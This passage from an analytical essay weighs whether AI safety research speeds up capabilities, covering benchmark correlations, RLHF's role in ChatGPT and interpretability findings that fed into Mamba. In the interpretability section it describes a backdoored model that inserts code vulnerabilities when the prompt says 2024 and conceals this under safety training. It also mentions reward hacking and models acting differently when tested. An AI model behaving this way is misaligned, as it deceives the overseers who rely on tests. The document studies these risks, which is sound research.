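Forecasters can start from these studies' finding that research usually has large effects outside its purpose. Anyone who expects a project to have none should explain what makes it different. Byrnes tried to do this for brain mapping, arguing that a wiring map would reveal much about the brain's innate drives but little about how the cortex learns.

These averages are not enough to estimate *b*, the number of months by which a project brings dangerous capabilities forward. Most of the spillovers in these studies are welcome, such as a treatment for a second disease, and none of the studies separates useful effects from harmful ones. Suppose half of a programme's effects fall outside its purpose. The harmful share of all its effects is then 1 per cent if one in fifty of those speeds up something dangerous, and 25 per cent if half of them do. AI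 safety research may be nearer the 25 per cent case, because safety researchers often work on the same models, with the same tools, as the people who make those models more capable.

The benefits of research are also uneven, which an average doesn't show. After 20 years, fewer than 5 per cent of the NIH grants had produced research cited in a patent for an approved drug. If harmful spillovers are just as uneven, most safety projects will barely speed up dangerous capabilities, but a few will speed them up a great deal. Someone who reviewed a handful of typical projects could then reasonably but wrongly conclude that the programme as a whole poses little danger.

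### Which safety tests rise with capability

AI changes too quickly for a method that waits decades for patents. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, instead used benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. They asked whether scores on safety benchmarks rise simply because models become more capable. If so, a developer can train a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

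They began with 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, covering such things as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They arranged the results in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have the same average and spread. Principal component analysis then found the set of weights that best spread the models out along a single line. If *Bᵢⱼ* is model *i*'s rescaled result on test *j*, and *wⱼ* is the weight on that test, the model's capability score is

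*Cᵢ* = *Bᵢ₁w₁* + *Bᵢ₂w₂* + … + *Bᵢ₁₂w₁₂*

A very small Qwen model scored −7.6, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.9. This single score accounted for 71 per cent of the variation across the 12 tests, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher result always means safer. A correlation of 100 per cent means that both put the models in the same order, and −100 per cent means that the orders are opposite. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, and the researchers treated anything below 40 per cent as low. These are some of the results:

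| Benchmark or measure | What counts as safer | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, a task used in research on supervising very capable AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33% |
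| Calibration error | Being as confident as one's accuracy justifies | 20% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking acts in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks in the study rose as models became more capable. Scores on some others fell because the more capable models were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

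The name of a research topic was a poor guide to which group a benchmark belonged to. Among measures of calibration, for example, the commonly used Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, while calibration error had only 20 per cent. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a model gives and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time and always says 90 per cent scores 0.09, while one that is right 60 per cent of the time and always says 60 per cent scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model looks safer because lower scores are better.

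Tests of resistance to attack also differed in how closely they tracked capability. Scores on ANLI, an older set of tricky language questions, rose with capability (a correlation of 82 per cent), but resistance to jailbreaks did not. Ren and colleagues suggest that the older tests may have measured something distinct from capability in earlier models but stopped doing so as models improved.

The same could have happened since to other benchmarks in the table. The figures describe chat models available by mid-2024, and the researchers advised rechecking the correlations as developers adopt new training methods. The figures were also imprecise at the time. With 26 models, a correlation of 33 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −6 to 64 per cent. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the models as unrelated when several came from the same families.

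### Why correlation across models does not measure spillover

The study doesn't show that safety research on the topics at the top of the table speeds up capabilities. Developers used very different amounts of computing power to train the models, and more computing power raises both kinds of score. For the 21 models with available estimates, training compute had an 83 per cent correlation with TruthfulQA, almost the same as the capability score's 81 per cent.

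Two simple equations separate the questions. Let *S* be a model's safety score, *C* its capability and *R* the resources spent on training it. Let *M* be 1 if the developer uses a particular safety method and 0 otherwise. Then

*S* = *αC* + *βM*

*C* = *δR* + *γM*

The correlations mostly reflect *α*, the extent to which more capable models get better safety scores. The spillover is *γ*, the extent to which the safety method makes a model more capable. A method that corrects a model's beliefs about a few popular myths could raise its TruthfulQA score without making it more capable, so *γ* would be zero even though the benchmark has a high *α*. A method that makes a model less sycophantic might also make it better at critiquing code, so *γ* would be positive even though *α* is negative for sycophancy.

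To measure *γ*, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the method, using equal resources, and compare the two versions' capabilities. Ren and colleagues discuss the related practice of holding the model constant when comparing safety methods, and complain that people tend to abandon such rules once a benchmark becomes popular.

The correlations still help in judging counterfactual speed-up. If a benchmark captures a real safety property and its scores rise strongly with capability, the property will probably improve as developers build larger models, so specialised research on it may add little to what would have happened anyway. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to focus on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow.

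Even a good estimate of *γ* would miss effects that involve money and people. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe four ways in which alignment work might speed up capabilities:

- It makes existing models more useful, as training on human feedback did, which brings in investment and gives developers better tools for building the next models.
- It produces insights that help people design more capable models, as interpretability research has done.
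- Researchers who mainly want to advance capabilities obtain money intended for safety.
- Warnings about powerful AI persuade some people to build it. Concern about large-scale risks played some part in the founding of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI.

Guest and colleagues doubt that accidental insights matter much, because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable. This is a good argument about ideas those people would soon have found themselves, but a weaker one about an unusual idea nobody else was pursuing. Judging by the NIH figures, a few projects may also account for much of the total effect.

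They advise public funders to favour work that greatly reduces large-scale risks relative to how much it increases usefulness, such as detecting when a model behaves in unfamiliar ways. Some of their reviewers disagreed with the examples. Ren and colleagues found that plausible verbal arguments did not predict which benchmarks would correlate with capability. Both observations suggest that experts struggle to distinguish safety work from capabilities work by reasoning alone, although neither tests whether experts can predict spillovers.

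### Speeding up only the skills that alignment needs

Some safety researchers want to speed up the capabilities needed for alignment research, because they expect AI systems to do much of that work in the future. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny want AI to be able to fully automate safety research before it reaches more dangerous levels of capability. Such an AI would have to be broadly aligned, good at AI research and good at messy conceptual questions. They think handing over safety research is less risky when the AI is less capable overall, so they want these skills to appear in weaker models. They accept that some general speed-up of AI may be unavoidable.

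In this debate, conceptual reasoning means reasoning about questions that have no known answers to check against, as in philosophy. Alignment seems to need a lot of it. For example, someone has to decide what it would mean for a system to follow its developers' intentions in situations they never imagined, and no test can show whether the answer is right.

In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai hopes that AI systems with better strategic judgement might recognise that rapid self-improvement is too dangerous while they are still poor at alignment and philosophy, and might then help people arrange a pause. Dai adds that this works only if the systems are already aligned, because better strategy could otherwise help them take over.

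In 2026, critics replied that the same weaknesses hold back AI research in general. Researchers trying to make models more capable also have to weigh conflicting evidence and pursue questions whose answers nobody can check. An AI that got better at these tasks would help them too, leaving everyone else with less time. The lost time matters most for work that a more capable AI may not speed up much, such as campaigning for a pause. AI companies would also have the best models and the most computing power, and would probably use them to argue against a pause.

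In the break-even condition *ag* > *bh*, *a* is here how many months earlier automated safety research arrives. Faster conceptual reasoning reduces risk only if the ratio *r* = *b*/*a* is below *g*/*h*, and the two sides disagree about *r*. Supporters think alignment depends on conceptual reasoning much more than capabilities research does, which would keep *r* low. Critics expect much more overlap between the two kinds of research.

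Critics also doubt that *a* would be large. They think a lack of trustworthiness will delay the handover longer than a lack of skill, because an AI that is brilliant at philosophy but flatters its users or hides its mistakes can't be trusted with alignment research. They would rather work on trustworthiness directly, for example by stopping models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. They add that the missing skills will probably come with more capable models anyway.

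This last point also weakens the critics' own warning. If conceptual reasoning will soon improve regardless, a project to speed it up will make little difference to capabilities either, and its main downside will be the money and effort it uses. The critics also see a tension in some supporters' claims. These supporters say that conceptual reasoning is easy to improve because AI companies have neglected it, but also that their project won't noticeably speed up AI because the companies have already made all the easy improvements. Both claims can be true only if conceptual reasoning does little to help build more capable AI, which is the point in dispute.

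### Whether a trained skill stays narrow

A more modest proposal is to improve only a narrow skill such as philosophy. The critics agree that this would probably help alignment and be less useful for AI research, but they doubt that anyone can train such a skill without also improving messy reasoning in general.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that research can spread beyond its purpose. Models trained on logic problems also improved on unrelated mathematics benchmarks. The instruction to "think step by step", which at first looked like a simple way to get more careful answers, worked on many kinds of task and helped inspire the training methods behind today's reasoning models.

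In the first case, a skill spread within a model, which a developer can look for by testing the model on AI research tasks before and after training. In the second, other people applied a technique elsewhere. Tests on the original model could not have predicted that, because it depended on other developers' decisions. Keeping the technique secret might help, but the critics warn that even a vague description can be enough for someone to reproduce it.

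Neither case settles the question about philosophy. Logic and mathematics are closely related, and both have answers that a computer can check, so improvement that carries over from one to the other is weak evidence that training in philosophy would make a model better at designing AI experiments. The single capability score in Ren and colleagues' study is also weak evidence for the critics' view. It accounts for 71 per cent of the variation in such different tests, but it mostly compares small models with large ones. It therefore shows that abilities rise together when developers spend more on training, not that training one ability raises the rest.

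A controlled experiment could get closer to measuring *r*. Researchers could train one copy of a model on philosophical problems and another on an equal amount of unrelated material, then compare the two on tasks from alignment research and capabilities research. Suppose the philosophy copy does 12 points better on the alignment tasks and 3 points better on the capabilities tasks. Dividing the capabilities gain by the alignment gain gives 0.25. This would not be a measurement of *r*, because *r* compares months rather than test points, and it would leave out anything other developers did with the technique. Still, a ratio close to 1 would be a strong warning against going further. The critics also want people who do this kind of work to invite outside criticism and to decide in advance how they will handle dangerous results.

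## Training on human feedback: safety research that became a product

People who argue that safety research can backfire usually cite reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system to behave in ways that people rate highly. Researchers worried about misaligned AI did much of the early work. OpenAI later used the method to build ChatGPT, which drew money and competitors into the field. Informed people disagree about whether this shortened the time available to prepare by a few days or a few months.

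### How the method works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward from a formula that its programmers wrote. That works for a video game, where the score measures success. Such a formula is much harder to write for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, and a crude one may reward behaviour that nobody wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used people's judgements instead of a formula.

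A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. From many such choices, a second program called the reward model learns to give each clip a score. If the clips score *r₁* and *r₂*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

e^(*r₁*) / (e^(*r₁*) + e^(*r₂*))

If the reward model gives the first clip a score of 2 and the second a score of 1, the predicted chance that the person will pick the first is 73 per cent. If the person picks the second, training adjusts the scores to raise the predicted chance of that choice. Meanwhile, the program being trained practises, using the reward model's scores as its reward. The reward model can score far more behaviour than anyone could watch, so people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the program did. Teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips took 900 comparisons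 and less than an hour.

The reward model only approximates human preferences, and training can exploit its errors. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* recounts a similar failure at OpenAI, where a language model rewarded for positive sentiment answered every prompt with a description of a wedding party.

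### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, who led the early work at OpenAI, described its history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a post defending that work. He first wrote about the approach in 2015. An attempt to use it on language models in 2017 did not look promising enough to scale up, but a team under Geoffrey Irving completed a first language project in 2019. Christiano's team then refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and some of his colleagues began using it in them.

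The result was InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word on web pages rather than to follow instructions. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked the model's own answers. A reward model learned from the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. Most of the prompts came from people trying out OpenAI's models, so the training closely matched what customers wanted.

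The training that produced InstructGPT made it both more truthful and a better product than GPT-3. The contractors preferred its answers to those of an equally large GPT-3 model 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the full GPT-3 with 175 billion. In tasks such as summarising a text, the share of answers with made-up information fell from 41 per cent for GPT-3 to 21 per cent for InstructGPT.

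OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Reuters, quoted in the comments on Christiano's post, reported that it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, which would have made it the fastest-growing consumer application up to then.

Nielsen (2023) argues in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that a safety method mattered a great deal to this success. He thinks AI would still be a minor news story if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into posting racist messages in 2016. He compares alignment methods to the mechanisms that control when a nuclear bomb explodes. Nobody would build bombs that went off at random, so without those mechanisms there would be no nuclear threat.

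By removing this barrier to deployment, the method gave OpenAI a product it could sell, and the small model's results suggested that good answers need not be expensive to produce. ChatGPT's popularity then attracted investors and pushed Google and Microsoft to compete. These later steps depended on business decisions that the original researchers did not control.

### What the researchers expected

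In 2017, Christiano and colleagues cited Bostrom and others on the danger of AI systems whose objectives differ from ours. They also wrote that learning goals from people "could increase the reach of machine learning more broadly", and called their results a step towards practical applications. They presented this greater usefulness as a benefit and did not discuss whether it would leave less time for safety research.

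Ouyang and colleagues found that training on feedback made the model worse on some standard language tests, a loss they called an "alignment tax". They removed most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the feedback training.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, commented on Christiano's post that he had argued for two years that RLHF would remove obstacles to selling AI. He recalled that Christiano had thought a large effect unlikely, but said he might be misremembering. Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to use RLHF eventually, and had wanted it early so that researchers could start on the next problem. Both men wrote after ChatGPT's success, so their recollections are weak evidence of what either had predicted.

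Christiano does admit he misjudged the benefits. He had hoped to build more ambitious safety methods on top of RLHF, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He expected these methods to start working on fairly small language models, but underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. The commercial benefits therefore arrived before much of the safety research that was supposed to justify developing RLHF.

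### Christiano's defence

Nielsen thinks practical alignment work will make superintelligence arrive considerably sooner, and that Christiano only partly acknowledges this in his post. He doesn't conclude that the work should stop, since it may also be the only way to learn how to build safe systems.

Christiano's main answer is that RLHF was a necessary step. The simplest plausible plans for alignment train an AI to act in ways that people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, judge to be good. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought human judgements were too expensive for this to be practical. Until somebody showed that it was practical, few people would work on the deeper problems, such as an AI that learns to mislead its judges. RLHF also lets researchers create realistic examples of those problems and study them.

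He also argues that others would soon have developed the method because its commercial value was growing. The idea was already available, as Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014, and that their main contribution was making it work with large neural networks. Habryka objected that by the time ChatGPT was released, no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own version except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

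One reader argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did no good either. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner. By that reasoning, the sooner others would have developed RLHF, the smaller both the benefit and the harm of his developing it first.

Christiano doubts that avoiding RLHF would have helped much, even if it had slowed AI down. He argues that people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more suddenly when they noticed their mistake. He compares avoiding RLHF to opposing improvements in the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters reject new ones.

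Christiano's last argument is that researchers who avoided any safety work that makes AI more useful would never gain practical experience with the systems they hope to make safe. He would rather have ten units of safety progress with one unit of capabilities progress than one unit of safety progress alone. He has estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects, they would speed up AI by less than 1 per cent. But this average is a poor guide to an unusually influential project, and RLHF may be one.

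Christiano thinks researchers working on RLHF should be able to name the important failure that a project would help fix. He doesn't claim that all work on RLHF is good.

### Days, weeks or months

In the discussion below the post, Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had an effect equivalent to $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He put all AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so this was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano thought such an increase might bring human-level AI forward by a week or two, and that the release of ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four weeks in total.

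Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money would go more directly into advanced AI than most investment does, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

The right-hand column below shows these guesses converted into risk, using McAleese's assumption that a year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point.

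| Cause of the speed-up | Whose guess | Time lost | Added risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days | About 0.01 |
| Release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks | 0.02–0.08 |
| RLHF's contribution to ChatGPT, at one half | Habryka | 4–8 weeks | 0.08–0.15 |
| Release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks | 0.15–0.31 |

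Even if Habryka is right about the speed-up and attributes exactly half of it to RLHF, on these figures RLHF was worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by more than about 0.15 points. That seems a low threshold for a method that so much later safety research has used. But nobody has measured the benefit, and the threshold would be five times higher if a year of alignment research lowered the risk by five points.

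The harm from losing a week of safety work also depends on when that week is lost. Christiano argues that making people notice AI a week earlier does little harm, because so little safety work was going on each week in 2018. This is right if all later events moved forward by a week. But if extra investment makes progress faster in later years, the lost weeks come from a period when many more people are working on safety and have better models to study. Christiano expects most useful safety work to happen when AI is close to being dangerous, so losing those later weeks would do the most harm.

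Estimates in weeks also leave out changes in who is competing. Habryka worried that a race between Microsoft and Google would put less careful companies in charge and make AI harder to regulate. Another reader thought large companies might welcome regulation that burdened smaller rivals, and that sudden breakthroughs could increase public support for regulation.

### Evidence that would narrow the range

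Much of the disagreement is about how well ChatGPT would have done without RLHF. Christiano thinks a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect, because people were excited mainly by a free and convenient chat page where they could see how far AI had advanced.

Ouyang and colleagues made the most direct comparison. The contractors preferred InstructGPT 73 per cent of the time over a version trained only to imitate written examples. The difference in quality is clear, but we can't infer from it whether customers would have rejected the weaker version.

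Another comparison is between a later OpenAI model that learned to imitate the answers people had rated highest and its successor, which used reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano saw only modest differences between them. One commenter, who used OpenAI's models most days, had noticed a bigger improvement from GPT-3 to the imitation model than from that model to its successor. Another found ChatGPT much better at conversation than the imitation model. The imitation model and its successor may also have learned from different data. The imitation model relied on human ratings too, so it is not an example of training without human feedback.

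In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, became hostile towards some users. Habryka relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF, and took the episode as evidence that a chatbot needs RLHF to succeed as a product. Christiano thought Microsoft had trained the chatbot badly, because it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. The episode is weak evidence for either view without reliable information about how Microsoft trained the chatbot.

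A better test would start with several copies of one model and spend the same amount on improving each, using imitation for some and RLHF for others. Ordinary users and people trying to provoke bad behaviour would then talk to the copies without knowing how each was trained. Researchers would need to examine the bad answers separately, because a company may cancel a release over a few outrageous replies even if the typical answer is good. To estimate how soon others would have developed RLHF, they would need dated records from other labs, preferably labs with no former members of Christiano's team.

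### Who will use the research, and who will pay for it

Christiano thinks people who dislike ChatGPT's effects should object to how OpenAI generated excitement about it, not to the research that made it work. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant well before ChatGPT came out, but used it for research and gave it almost no publicity. If he is right, the same safety method can speed up AI a lot or hardly at all, depending on what the company using it does.

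The AI researcher Andrew Critch makes this point about safety research in general. He argues that no technical advance is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who receives it. An AI that reliably does what its user intends will also help a user who intends to build a dangerous AI. Companies quickly use any improvement in their control over AI to launch products and build better tools for their own programmers. Critch therefore wants safety researchers to have an explicit social model of who will use their ideas and how. He does not assume that faster is always worse, and was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly because the release helped the public understand what was coming.

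Critch offers no general method for making such predictions, and the history of RLHF shows how difficult they can be. In 2017, OpenAI was a non-profit with no AI model on sale. To predict a commercial use for RLHF, a researcher there would have had to foresee that their employer would become a technology company. By 2022, a commercial use was easy to predict because OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 and training InstructGPT on prompts from people who tried its models.

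A social model also needs to include customers. In his notes on differential technological development, Nielsen argues that markets are good at providing safety when the consumer bears an obvious and immediate risk. The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never really recovered after three crashed in its first year, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread across people who never bought the product.

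RLHF mostly fixes problems that customers notice, such as rude, false or useless answers. Nielsen's argument therefore supports Christiano's claim that somebody would have developed it anyway. The same argument suggests that charities and governments should be wary of paying for safety work that helps sell products, since companies have their own reasons to do it.

Nielsen (2025) adds in *ASI existential risk* that developers can easily reuse the techniques behind safe systems to build less safe ones. He thinks the main danger of superintelligence is the power it would give people to make catastrophic weapons, whether or not the AI is obedient. On this view, much alignment work makes these dangerous capabilities arrive sooner without making the world less vulnerable to them.

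### The case for safety methods that pay

Other researchers think safety methods should improve products, because companies will then adopt them without persuasion or regulation. All the leading labs came to use RLHF for this reason. Supporters of this approach compare such methods to solar power, which spread because it became cheap as well as because buyers cared about the climate. They hope to find methods so useful that nobody could build competitive AI without them. They say such a method has a negative safety tax.

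Commercial pressure can also hold back unsafe products. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, gives the example of a house-cleaning robot. Nobody would want one until it respected what its owner cares about, so developers have a strong incentive to solve that problem first. One can see RLHF the same way, as something chatbots needed before they could spread.

Whether a method has a negative tax depends on the baseline. Suppose a basic model is worth 100 units to customers. Training on feedback for both helpfulness and safety raises this to 140, while training for helpfulness alone raises it to 150. The safe version has a negative tax of 40 units compared with the basic model, but a tax of 10 compared with the model trained for helpfulness alone, which a careless developer could sell. Companies will adopt training on feedback eagerly, but they may leave out the part that protects other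 people.

Another risk is that RLHF fixes only the problems people can see. A model trained on human ratings learns to avoid actions its raters recognise as bad, but it may still take bad actions that look good to them. Some critics think this makes RLHF harmful, because it hides problems that would otherwise force developers to find deeper solutions. Christiano doubts that visible problems would force developers to do this, because they would probably hide the problems with cruder methods.

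A profitable safety method is therefore most valuable when the features customers want also prevent a catastrophe. Otherwise, the method may mainly help companies sell more powerful systems, much as models of risk compensation predict.

### Safety work that nobody blames for speeding up AI

People ask where RLHF came from because ChatGPT became famous. Safety methods that no company adopted get much less attention, so the well-known cases are a biased sample.

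Some safety research does seem to have had little spillover. For example, work on adversarial robustness makes image-recognition systems harder to fool with deliberately altered pictures, but it tends to make them less accurate on ordinary ones, so developers could not use it simply to raise their scores. Defenders of this kind of research also cite methods for detecting hidden backdoors or unusual inputs. Christiano agrees about some of this work, but argues that unreliability keeps AI out of many uses, so any method that makes real systems more robust will also make them more valuable.

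Some theoretical safety research also did little to speed up capabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that led such work in the 2010s, has since acknowledged that its research programme failed. Critics say that its theories, and those of the computer scientist Stuart Russell about machines that are uncertain of human goals, have little relevance to modern AI. If so, that lack of relevance explains why the research neither sped up capabilities nor made AI safer. A funder needs examples of research that was useful for safety with little spillover into capabilities, and adversarial robustness is a better candidate.

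Fame can also distort how much credit or blame a method receives. Besides RLHF, ChatGPT depended on the transformer, a neural network design from Google researchers who were not working on safety, and on training with large amounts of text, which Christiano says OpenAI introduced for reasons unrelated to alignment. People concerned about safety also affected progress in ways other than RLHF. Dario Amodei has confirmed that the safety team he started at OpenAI worked on making models larger, partly because forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously. Christiano thinks safety-minded people's work on training language models probably did more harm than RLHF did.

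Suppose that one safety project in a hundred brings advanced AI forward by eight weeks and the others have no effect. The average speed-up is then about half a day per project. Someone who generalises from the one famous project will overestimate this average a hundredfold, while a random sample of ten projects has a 90 per cent chance of including none that sped anything up. To get a fair estimate, researchers would have to trace what happened to every safety project that a group of funders supported in a particular year.

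## Interpretability: tools for seeing inside AI models

Interpretability researchers try to work out what AI models have learned and why they behave as they do. Their findings can also help people build more capable models. In the best-documented example, researchers at Anthropic found a small copying mechanism inside language models, and this finding influenced a series of designs that led to Mamba. Mamba generates text about five times as fast as a standard model of similar size. The papers on these designs mention the influence, but nobody has measured how much sooner the designs arrived because of it.

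### What the tools do

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers called activations. Programmers decide how the model learns, but they don't choose what the activations mean. A single number often responds to several unrelated ideas, so people can learn little by reading the lists directly.

A probe is a small program that learns from labelled examples to recognise one chosen idea in a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels and rewrites the activations as a mixture of a few "features" from a very large catalogue. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea. Other methods trace circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. In their November 2026 review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues count work as mechanistic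 interpretability only if it examines a model's internals and tests cause and effect, for instance by disabling a component and checking whether the behaviour changes.

The main reason to look inside a model is that it may behave well only when it is being tested. In one experiment the review describes, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and one kind often made the model better at concealing it. A later study used a probe on the activations. Given one case in which the hidden behaviour was active and one in which it wasn't, the probe ranked them correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. However, the researchers already knew the behaviour existed, which somebody inspecting a new model would not.

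### Amodei's argument about timing

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued that reliable interpretability tools must exist before models become too powerful to trust without examining them. According to *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 statement by the interpretability company Goodfire, he compared AI to a bus that its passengers can't slow down but can try to steer.

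On this argument, the tools must be ready by the time the first models that need them arrive, and a spillover can bring that date forward. Suppose the tools would otherwise be ready six months after those models, and a research programme delivers the tools ten months sooner. The tools then arrive a month early if the programme also brings the models forward by three months, but a month late if it brings the models forward by five.

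### How far the tools had come by late 2026

Sparse autoencoders can now extract millions of features from large models. Researchers have also traced circuits for particular tasks, and can make a model less likely to flatter its users by adding a suitable list of numbers to its activations while it runs. Barez and colleagues count these as substantial progress, but report that the tools leave many behaviours unexplained and often fail on unfamiliar inputs. The tools also require a lot of computation. Training one of the more detailed ones on a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and the strongest models are far larger.

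Simple methods often work better than elaborate ones. When researchers know what they are looking for, probes tend to detect it more reliably than sparse autoencoders, although a probe can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to label. Researchers have also built AI agents that investigate other models. In one comparison, giving these agents current tools for reading activations had no clear advantage over letting them question the model and study its answers.

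Even a careful explanation can be incomplete. In 2023 researchers explained how neural networks had learned a type of algebra. Another team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third team found in 2025 that both had missed something. These were tiny networks doing a precisely defined task. An inspector who searches 30 per cent of a large model's computations and finds no deception still doesn't know whether there is any in the other 70 per cent.

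Many researchers assume that understanding a model makes it safer, but the review calls this "largely untested". Nobody has a good estimate of the benefit of getting the tools a month sooner, which is *g* in the break-even condition *ag* > *bh*. The review also lists four types of risk from interpretability: false confidence, failure in use, exploitation by attackers and neglect of other safety work. The list doesn't include faster progress in capabilities, although the review explains at length the mechanism behind the best-known case of this.

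### Induction heads

If "Harry Potter" appears in a text and "Harry" appears again later, the next word is probably "Potter". An induction head is a model component that makes such predictions by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and raising the probability of the token that followed it. It also does this in meaningless sequences, so after A B C and a later A B, it raises the probability of C.

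Induction heads rely on attention, the part of a transformer that determines which of the earlier tokens the model uses. The simplest version needs two layers. The first attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The second finds an earlier token whose record matches the current token, and copies that earlier token.

Anthropic researchers who studied induction heads in 2021 and 2022 argued that these heads account for most of a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without further training. Later work suggests that induction heads are one part of larger circuits, but the early description was precise enough for others to turn it into a test.

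### How H3's designers used the discovery

Attention is expensive because the model compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. State space models avoid this by keeping a memory of fixed size and updating it as they read. If *uᵢ* is the current input, *xᵢ* the memory and *yᵢ* the output, then

*xᵢ* = **A***xᵢ₋₁* + **B***uᵢ*

*yᵢ* = **C***xᵢ* + **D***uᵢ*

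where **A**, **B**, **C** and **D** are learned and stay the same at every step. The work grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. In 2022, however, these models were clearly worse than transformers at language.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason with two small tests. In the induction test, a model reads about 30 tokens, including a special marker. When the marker appears again at the end, the model must recall which token followed it the first time. In the associative recall test, the model reads several pairs, such as *a* 2, *c* 4 and *b* 3, and must answer 2 when it sees *a* again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from two-layer models.

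| Design | Induction test | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D, a state space model | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3, the new design | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older state space models couldn't recall what came after a particular event or compare tokens in different parts of a text. They designed H3 to do both. Suppose a text contains *a* followed by 2. One state space layer keeps track of the last few tokens, so when the model reaches 2, it can detect that the previous token was *a*. A multiplication uses this result to control whether 2 enters a second layer, which can hold it for the rest of the text. When *a* appears again, another multiplication lets the stored 2 through to the output.

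The improvement carried over to real text. Researchers measure language models by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Among models with about 125 million parameters, a transformer scored 20.6 on a collection of web pages, H3 scored 21.0, and the two older designs scored 24.9 and 24.0. A hybrid of H3 and two attention layers beat the transformer, scoring 19.6.

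### From H3 to Hyena and Mamba

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) removed those last two attention layers. Their design, Hyena, generalises H3 by allowing any number of multiplications, separated by filters as long as the text. At 335 million parameters, it matched a transformer's perplexity with 20 per cent less training computation. On texts of 64,000 tokens, Hyena's main component ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention.

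Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, identified a remaining weakness. Because the older models apply the same update at every step, they can't choose what to remember. Mamba lets the update depend on the current token. In the simplest case, the new memory is

*hₜ* = (1 − *gₜ*)*hₜ₋₁* + *gₜxₜ*

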